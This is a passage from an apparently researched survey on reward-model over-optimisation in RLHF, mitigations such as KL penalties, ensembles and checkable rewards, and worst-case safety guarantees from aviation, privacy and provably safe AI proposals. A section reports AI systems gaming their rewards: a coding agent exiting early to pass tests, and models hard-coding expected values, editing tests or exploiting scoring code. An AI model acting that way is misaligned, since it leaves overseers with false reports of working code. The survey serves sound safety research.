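The learned reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that number sees steady progress even as the model's actual quality falls back to its starting level. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, actual quality peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt.

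Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The reinforcement learning curve also describes methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a simple quadratic fit.

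More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. By this formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain by only about 11% and justifies adding 2.3 to the KL budget.

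### What the KL penalty does

The KL penalty, weighted by β, discourages answers that the reference model would almost never give. But it applies to every departure from that model, even where the learned reward is correct.

The penalty also gives limited protection when the learned reward is wrong. At β = 0.1, overstating an answer's reward by 0.5 multiplies its probability relative to a correctly scored answer by 148. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss from using a learned reward instead of the true one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

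In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a higher penalty β made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would, but did not change the true reward at any given distance from that model. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also reduce performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a penalty weight (β) of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation with a single reward model, and performance fell significantly.

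### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. This can happen when the error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that the probability of an error above t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail. A policy can raise the total probability of answers with errors above t to 10/t. This adds about 10 or more to the average learned reward, since each of those answers scores at least t too high. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a million to 1%, and the KL divergence is 0.08. At t = 1,000,000, it rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, and the divergence is only 0.00015. The policy can therefore increase the learned reward by any amount with almost no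 KL divergence, while nearly all of its answers stay the same and the true reward does not improve.

With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the same manoeuvre requires a KL divergence of about 10 however large t is, because extreme answers are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

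Researchers tested whether two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, produced heavy-tailed scores. The scores for tens of thousands of random or generated texts mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts that the larger model scored too highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 but gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

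Heavy-tailed errors do not seem to explain the over-optimisation seen in ordinary reward models. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality, and think future reward models may have heavier tails. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the harmful policies. A reward with fixed upper and lower limits rules out this particular failure.

### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping ends training near the peak of the true reward. It requires no extra computation, but the developer needs a measure of quality that the optimisation has not made unreliable. KL divergence alone is not enough to locate the peak, because the KL divergence at which it occurs depends on the reward model and the training method. For example, reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

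Developers can use a second reward model to decide when to stop optimising, but it may share the errors of the one used in training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) evaluated their models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a general language model not trained on those data. The evaluation with the general model revealed more reward hacking, so a developer who relied on the larger reward model would have stopped too late.

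Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look at the reward model's internal representation of each answer. They train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The method flags an answer if chance would produce a greater distance less than 1% of the time, and a rising share of flagged answers is a signal to stop training. This test would miss a hack that resembles ordinary answers.

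### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. The new comparisons cover the kinds of answers the model has begun to give, where the old reward model was least reliable.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model for each round. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, the gain rises by b · d · ln k. In the example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, splitting the run into two rounds raises the gain at d = 4.48 from 0.90 to 1.52. This calculation assumes that the distances covered in each round add up and that every new reward model is as good as the first. They did not test it, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short.

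Fresh data cannot correct mistakes that human judges keep making. Judges of language-model answers typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. They can also be fooled consistently, as with a robot hand, cited by Gao and colleagues, that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Judges making more comparisons of the same kind would have rewarded the same trick.

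### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Disagreement among them suggests that the comparisons used to train them are not enough to judge that answer. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table shows all three applied to two made-up answers, with the variance multiplied by 0.5 in the third.

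| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Sound | 0.8 from every model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mean ranks the suspect answer above the sound one, and both cautious rules reverse that order. Taking the lowest score is a small max-min problem whose uncertainty set is the five reward models. It would give a guarantee if at least one of the five never overstated the true reward, but nothing in the training ensures that.

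Coste and colleagues used the same kind of artificial judge as Gao and colleagues. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the judgements to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation. Ensembles improved the final true reward over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, removed the rest with no notable loss of performance.

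Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, using real human preferences, reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They varied the random seed in pretraining, when a network first learns from general text, as well as in the later training on comparisons. Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more and made better ensembles. On a summarisation task, best-of-n answers beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with one whose members did not.

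Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared errors. A model trained to be a helpful assistant began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in an ensemble gave these habits high scores, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction once answers move far from the training data.

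Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved a matching result. If the errors of an ensemble's reward models average out to zero, a large enough ensemble leads to the same policy as the true reward would, but errors that all the models share remain.

Varied ensembles also take a lot of compute, because each member needs its own pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute needed by giving one network three output layers. This network performed about as well as three separate reward models in a test with an artificial judge. But the three outputs share nearly all of the network, so they are likely to share the kind of errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

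### A return to pessimism in 2026

Two papers from 2026 start from the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it to best-of-n sampling, in four steps:

1. Generate typical answers with the language model.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for those answers.
3. When choosing among new answers, measure the small network's prediction error on each one.
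4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the learned reward, and keep the answer with the highest result.

The small network predicts well for answers like those it trained on and badly for unusual ones, so its error serves as an estimate of uncertainty. An earlier pessimistic method with strong guarantees keeps the distribution of chosen answers close to the original model's. Yu and colleagues judged it too conservative in practice because it penalises good unusual answers as much as bad ones.

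Researchers tested the caution method with a three-billion-parameter language model, training the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

| Test | Learned reward alone | Reward minus caution penalty | Caution penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
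| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. But on the two unfamiliar tests, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the learned reward worked best. This suggests that the reward model was of little use there, and that these tests measure how well a method avoids a bad reward more than how well it uses a good one. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards, but the proof does not cover the language model in the experiments.

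Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single learned reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards. An adversary may change this distribution to make the answer look worse, but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The resulting reward has a closed form:

r̃ = −β ln E[ e^(−r/β) ]

A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the lowest possible reward. If the distribution is normal, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The three rules that Coste and colleagues compared are therefore versions of one formula. For the suspect answer above, the results are:

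| β | Full formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −19.00 |

At β = 0.1, the approximation is far below the lowest of the five scores, so it is much too conservative. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few members provide little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. With five members, even the variance is uncertain by about 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical. The formula helps only if the distribution reflects how wrong the reward model may be. If all the members make the same mistake, the variance is zero and there is no penalty.

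### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can avoid a learned reward by using a program to compare a mathematics answer with the known solution or run code against tests. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used such checks for its first version, R1-Zero, because they found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. They also abandoned rewards for individual reasoning steps, partly for the same reason.

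*DAPO* (2025), which describes ByteDance's system of the same name, also cites reward hacking as the reason for scoring answers with a rule. An answer earns 1 if it matches the solution and −1 otherwise. These rewards are bounded, so the heavy-tail failure cannot occur. The checker can still be wrong, and DAPO's developers had to work around two of its weaknesses.

Because mathematical expressions are hard for programs to parse, the developers had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new answer is a + b + c. This makes checking reliable but loses information, since the correct answer (1 + √5)/2 and the incorrect answer (2 + √3)/3 both become 8. The check also doesn't cover how the model reached its number.

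The other weakness was that the system failed answers that ran past the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. When the developers excluded these cut-off answers from training, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 30 to 36.

Many tasks have no such check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it describes a reward model that writes out its judgement, using a separate list of criteria for each prompt. The developers of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) put nearly all their effort into creating more tasks with checkable results. They describe their optimisation procedure as unremarkable and attribute nearly all of the improvement from this stage of training to the new tasks.

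### Who kept the KL penalty

DAPO's developers removed the KL penalty in March 2025. They argued that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, whereas a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from it. The paper's step-by-step results measure the effects of five other changes but not of removing the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a paper on training with very long outputs, followed DAPO in dropping the penalty.

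The argument for removing the penalty is stronger when a program computes the reward, because a penalty that guards against errors in a learned reward is less useful if the reward is nearly always right. But some developers removed it for other reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, explains that the penalty was dropped because the reference model did not fit in the memory of the two processors used for training.

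DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in V3.2 but varied its strength between subjects. Its engineers found that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in subjects such as mathematics. They also corrected their estimate of the KL divergence. Under the old estimate, a token whose probability had fallen to a thousandth of its reference value received a weight of about 1,000 in the update, which made training noisy.

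Several smaller projects from 2026 also kept the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a model that helps with peer review and sets β at 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) describes a model for catalytic materials and lists degraded language, drifting formats and exploitative outputs as the dangers to guard against. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end of a task, though that term measures the distance from a recent version of the policy, not from a fixed reference model.

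### Reward hacking that remains

Checkable rewards have not ended reward hacking, because a model can learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a coding agent that learned during training to exit a program early with a code that the tests counted as success. In the February 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes hard-coded the values that tests expected instead of solving the problem, or changed the tests themselves. Three months later, in the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic reported about two-thirds less of this hard-coding.

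In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, where it could see the scoring code, and in less than 1% of its runs on a broader set of software tasks. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold once models could manipulate the reward, which the models in their experiments were too weak to do.

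System cards describe how a finished model behaves on the company's own tests. They generally omit the training objective, the strength of any KL penalty and how the company combines its reward models, so outsiders can't tell which safeguard, if any, produced an improvement such as the one in Claude 4. Even developers that release their models' weights can leave important details out of their reports. DAPO's developers complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key parts of the methods behind o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Their first attempt with standard GRPO scored 30 on the mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model.

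## Guarantees that stayed in use at scale

Most language-model developers rely on heuristics, but some worst-case guarantees have lasted in other fields. They are used in the H∞ satellite controllers that Samad and Annaswamy count among the successes of control engineering, in a system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, and in methods for training models on sensitive text and for putting error ranges on predictions. A guarantee against altered images has reached large image classifiers but has had less practical use.

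### A backup that takes over

Run-time assurance leaves a complex controller unproved and adds a simple one that can override it. The complex controller may be a neural network or a human pilot. In one version that Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe, a monitor repeats these steps:

1. Predict the state that the complex controller's next command would lead to.
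2. Simulate a fixed backup manoeuvre from that state.
3. If the manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe, such as level flight, pass the command on.
4. Otherwise, start the backup manoeuvre now.

The last step is safe because the previous round already checked the manoeuvre from the current state. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays within its limits, whatever the complex controller does. This assumes that the sensor readings are correct and the simulation matches the real machine.

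The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this idea to fighter aircraft. It compares the path of a recovery manoeuvre with a digital terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g). In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

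Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the system's co-developer, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. In about 2022, Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reported that all active F-22s, nearly all of the US Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s had the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports plans to put it on two more types of aircraft, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported in December that Israel is buying a system of this kind for its F-16s for tens of millions of dollars.

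Counting saves requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself.

The system's requirements ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues call this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

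These priorities leave gaps in the protection. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying or turn the system off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The proof cannot provide such an estimate because it covers only an idealised machine.

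*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS, a fighter aircraft system, contains no machine learning. It considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, and a standard for using run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft already exists. Auto GCAS only partly supports that view, because its complex controller is a human pilot.

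### Barrier functions

Auto GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot to the backup. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual intervention. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative elsewhere. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that each action u must satisfy:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

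Here x is the state, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine may approach the limit, but it must do so more slowly as h shrinks. If α simply multiplies h by a constant k, h never falls below its starting value times e^(−kt), so it stays positive. A safety filter selects the permitted action closest to the complex controller's output.

Take a car heading for a wall at speed v, with d metres to go and brakes that can slow it by up to 8 metres per second every second (8 m/s²). Using h = d does not work, because the brakes do not immediately affect how fast the distance shrinks. A car two metres from the wall at motorway speed also has a positive d, though it is bound to crash. The filter needs a function that accounts for the stopping distance, v²/16:

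h = 16d − v²

ḣ = −16v − 2vu = −2v(8 + u)

Here u is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. With k = 1, the condition becomes

u ≤ −8 + h/(2v)

At a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), the filter allows the following:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1,200 | No practical restriction |
| 50 m | 400 | 2 m/s² |
| 40 m | 240 | −2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 80 | −6 m/s² |
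| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking makes ḣ zero, so the car always has at least one permitted action. A larger k delays the intervention but makes it more abrupt. With k = 4, the driver could still hold a steady speed at 30 metres.

The guarantee depends on the car being able to brake at 8 m/s². If a wet road reduces the available braking to 6 m/s², the car needs 33 metres to stop. At 26 metres h is still positive, but the car will hit the wall at about 9 m/s even under full braking. A designer who assumes 6 m/s² avoids this crash but makes the car brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

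For a machine with many state variables, finding a suitable h is the hard part. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no explicit formula for h. Like Auto GCAS, the system simulates a backup manoeuvre, here a level 180-degree turn, and it uses the smallest safety margin along the way as h. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command, smoothly raising the backup's share to 100% as h falls to zero.

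They tested the system in September 2024 on a modified F-16, with 14 test points over five flights. As far as they know, it was the first use of barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed first against the ceiling and then against the floor.

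Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but their plots show the g-force exceeding its limit by fractions of a g. The proof uses a simplified model in which the aircraft is a point mass, there is no wind, and the delay between a command and its effect is simpler than the real one. Adding a margin to the limit would prevent the overshoots but would make the system more conservative. The system already stepped in well above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the system.

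### Private training

A language model can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them to strangers. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. Let A be any set of possible outcomes of training. Whether or not the data include a given example, the probabilities must satisfy

P(A with the example) ≤ e^ε · P(A without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The standard training method has three parts:

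1. **Clip.** Compute the gradient, the change to the network that each example calls for, separately for every example. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to C.
2. **Add noise.** Sum the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to C, which hides the effect of any one example.
3. **Account.** Work out the total privacy loss over all the training steps, and choose the noise so that the total stays within the target.

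The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect its 2020 census results, and Google uses it to train word prediction in its phone keyboard. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) applied differential privacy to the whole pretraining of a language model with one billion parameters. At its release, the model was the largest open-weight model with such a guarantee. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

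Leaving δ aside, an ε of 2 means that including a sequence can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. An attacker who starts with even odds that a sequence was in the data can therefore become at most 88% sure that it was. The allowance for δ is less strict than it looks, because the data contain about 13 billion sequences. A method that published each one with probability δ would satisfy the definition and reveal one or two of them on average. The Gaussian noise used in VaultGemma's training does not fail in that way.

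Private training needs enormous batches because of the noise it adds. VaultGemma's training added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61C to each of about a billion parameters, where C is the maximum length of a clipped gradient. The total length of the noise was therefore about 19,000C. A batch held about 518,000 sequences, so the noise was about 4% of the longest possible sum of clipped gradients. With a batch of 5,000, the same noise would have been nearly four times as long as the longest possible sum for that batch. Random sampling also helps the privacy accounting, because any given sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a batch and so affected about four of the 100,000 training steps.

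The loss of quality is large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size without the guarantee, and with the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
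| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put private training roughly five years behind ordinary training. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and methods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma's answers averaged 43% for factual accuracy on questions about AI and 40% on science, while Gemma 3 1B's averaged 52% and 50%.

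In return, the protection against memorisation seems to work. Google's researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested did so at a detectable rate.

This guarantee's premise is unusually easy to satisfy because it concerns only the training program. The developers choose the sampling, clipping and noise, so the guarantee holds for any text as long as the program has no bugs. But it protects individual sequences, not people or facts. Some documents could enter the data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For seven copies together, ε can reach 14, which allows an outcome to become more than a million times as likely as it would be without them. A secret repeated on many web pages has even less protection.

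### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns any model's predictions into ranges that contain the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose a company predicts delivery times and wants ranges that are right at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 past deliveries that the model did not train on and sorts the prediction errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 12 minutes, the company gives each new delivery a range from 12 minutes before the predicted time to 12 minutes after it.

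The proof assumes that the new delivery is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With n past cases and an allowed error rate of a, the general rule is to use the error in place (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because bad predictions only make the ranges wider.

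Sorting past errors takes very little computation, but the company has to hold some data back from training, and the ranges may be too wide to be useful. The guarantee also holds only on average across all deliveries. If four deliveries in five are easy, ranges that are right for 95% of easy deliveries and 70% of hard ones still satisfy a 90% guarantee.

Distribution shift violates the assumption of exchangeability. If the errors follow a normal curve and roadworks double their spread, the same 12-minute ranges will be right only about 59% of the time. On election night in 2020, The Washington Post used conformal methods to estimate ranges for the uncounted votes. Exchangeability is doubtful there too, because counties that report early may differ from those that report late.

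The company cannot make its data exchangeable, but it can count its misses once the deliveries arrive. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed widening the ranges after each miss and narrowing them slightly after each success. They proved that the long-run share of misses then approaches the target even if the data are not exchangeable. This weaker guarantee allows a run of misses just after a sudden change. It is also of no use when the true outcomes never become known.

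### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound above one half on the probability of that answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, then no change smaller than

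R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. The proof works for any classifier, since it depends only on the noise.

Classifiers usually do badly on noisy images. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a remedy in which a ready-made diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. This brought the guarantee to large models without retraining them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who introduced the technique in 2022, certified 71% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as correctly classified under any change of size up to 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the technique with a classifier that scores 88.6% on ImageNet.

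A change of that size is very small for a photograph. Spread evenly over a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, it changes each value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel or putting a sticker on a road sign usually makes a much larger change. The certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer will stay the same, so an answer can be certified even if it mistakes a lorry for a bus.

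More noise allows larger certificates but makes the classifier less accurate. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives these results for basic smoothing on handwritten digits, where turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1:

| Noise (σ) | Correct with no change | Certified up to 0.5 | Certified up to 1.0 | Certified up to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
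| 0.25 | 96.6% | 85.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 90.2% | 70.6% | 23.8% |
| 1.0 | 77.0% | 62.4% | 42.8% | 18.6% |

The zeros come partly from the limited number of copies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepts a 0.1% risk of a wrong certificate. Even if all 10,000 get the same answer, p can be no higher than 0.9993, so R cannot exceed 3.2σ, or 0.8 at the lowest noise level. Running a classifier 10,000 times per image is practical for a test on 500 images, but not for most services that handle millions.

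### What the survivors share

These guarantees cover narrow properties. Most also have a cheap check and a premise that the designer can enforce or monitor, but each case fits differently:

| Method | Property | Check | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time assurance | The machine stays within stated limits | Simulate one manoeuvre | Partly monitored: the system can detect failed sensors, but not every error in its map or model |
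| Private training | No sequence has much influence | Cheap accounting, but costly training | Enforced by the training program |
| Conformal prediction | Ranges are right often enough on average | Sort past errors | Monitored, once the truth is known |
| Randomised smoothing | Small changes do not alter the answer | Thousands of runs per image | The designer controls the noise, but not the size of an attacker's changes |

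Randomised smoothing fits this pattern least well, which may explain why it remains mainly a research method. The guarantee in private training is easy to check but still reduces the model's quality, and developers accept that loss mainly where a leak would be serious. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does not interfere with the pilot until the last second or two before a crash would happen.

The four methods also have proofs that don't depend on the details of the complex part. Engineers can install a new autopilot, network or classifier without finding a new theorem, although they may have to repeat the training or calibration. The theorems for pessimistic offline learning, by contrast, require conditions on what the value functions can represent, and a bigger network can violate those conditions.

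That independence also limits what the guarantees cover. Auto GCAS does not stop a pilot from attacking the wrong target, and VaultGemma's privacy guarantee does not make its answers true. Combining several narrow guarantees is also difficult. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design with separate monitors for ground collisions and forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise at once, the system avoids the ground first and may enter the forbidden airspace. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but they warn that integration greatly increases cost and development time.

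## Proposals for provably safe advanced AI

The guarantees that have lasted cover narrow properties, such as keeping an aircraft above the terrain. Some researchers want a much broader guarantee for AI systems that may match or outperform people at most tasks. They want reason to be confident that such a system will not cause a catastrophe, even one nobody described in advance.

Proposals for provably safe advanced AI form two families. In the first, the AI system, or a check placed in front of it, relies on the most alarming theory of the world that still fits the data. In the second, engineers write a separate model of the world and use a program to check the AI system's outputs against it. Both families need the four parts of any worst-case guarantee: an uncertainty set, a search for the worst case, a search for the best policy, and the real world's inclusion in the set. Both also need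 an exact definition of harm, which nobody has for a system that acts in the world at large. Control engineers seldom have this problem because they can usually say what counts as failure.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent whose candidate models can include every computable world. Each model starts with some weight, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that predict the observations well. The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

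1. Rank the world models by weight, and keep the top ones until they hold more than a share β of the total.
2. Choose the policy whose lowest expected return in any of the kept models is highest. Call this return the pessimistic value.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and work out what the mentor would earn in that world.
4. Let the mentor act if those earnings exceed the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise, follow the chosen policy.

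The main theorem concerns any event that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity can recognise. The probability that the agent never causes this event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the initial weight of the true world model. The proof uses an altered copy of that model with initial weight cw. The copy matches the true world until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever after. Until the event, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the copy keeps c times the weight of the true model. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the kept models. It predicts zero reward for causing the event, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

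The designers therefore don't have to list the catastrophes they fear, but the agent has to be extremely cautious. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β, the share of the total weight that the agent may ignore, to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which gives the true model time to gain weight. If w rises to one half, the agent may ignore five millionths of the total.

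The theorem also applies equally to beneficial and harmful actions that have never been taken before. For example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves both the first use of a new medicine and the first release of a new poison to its mentor. The guarantee against catastrophe therefore depends on the mentor never causing one.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of calling the mentor approaches zero. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the first. The results do not bound how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and the proofs assume that the true reward never falls below some positive minimum.

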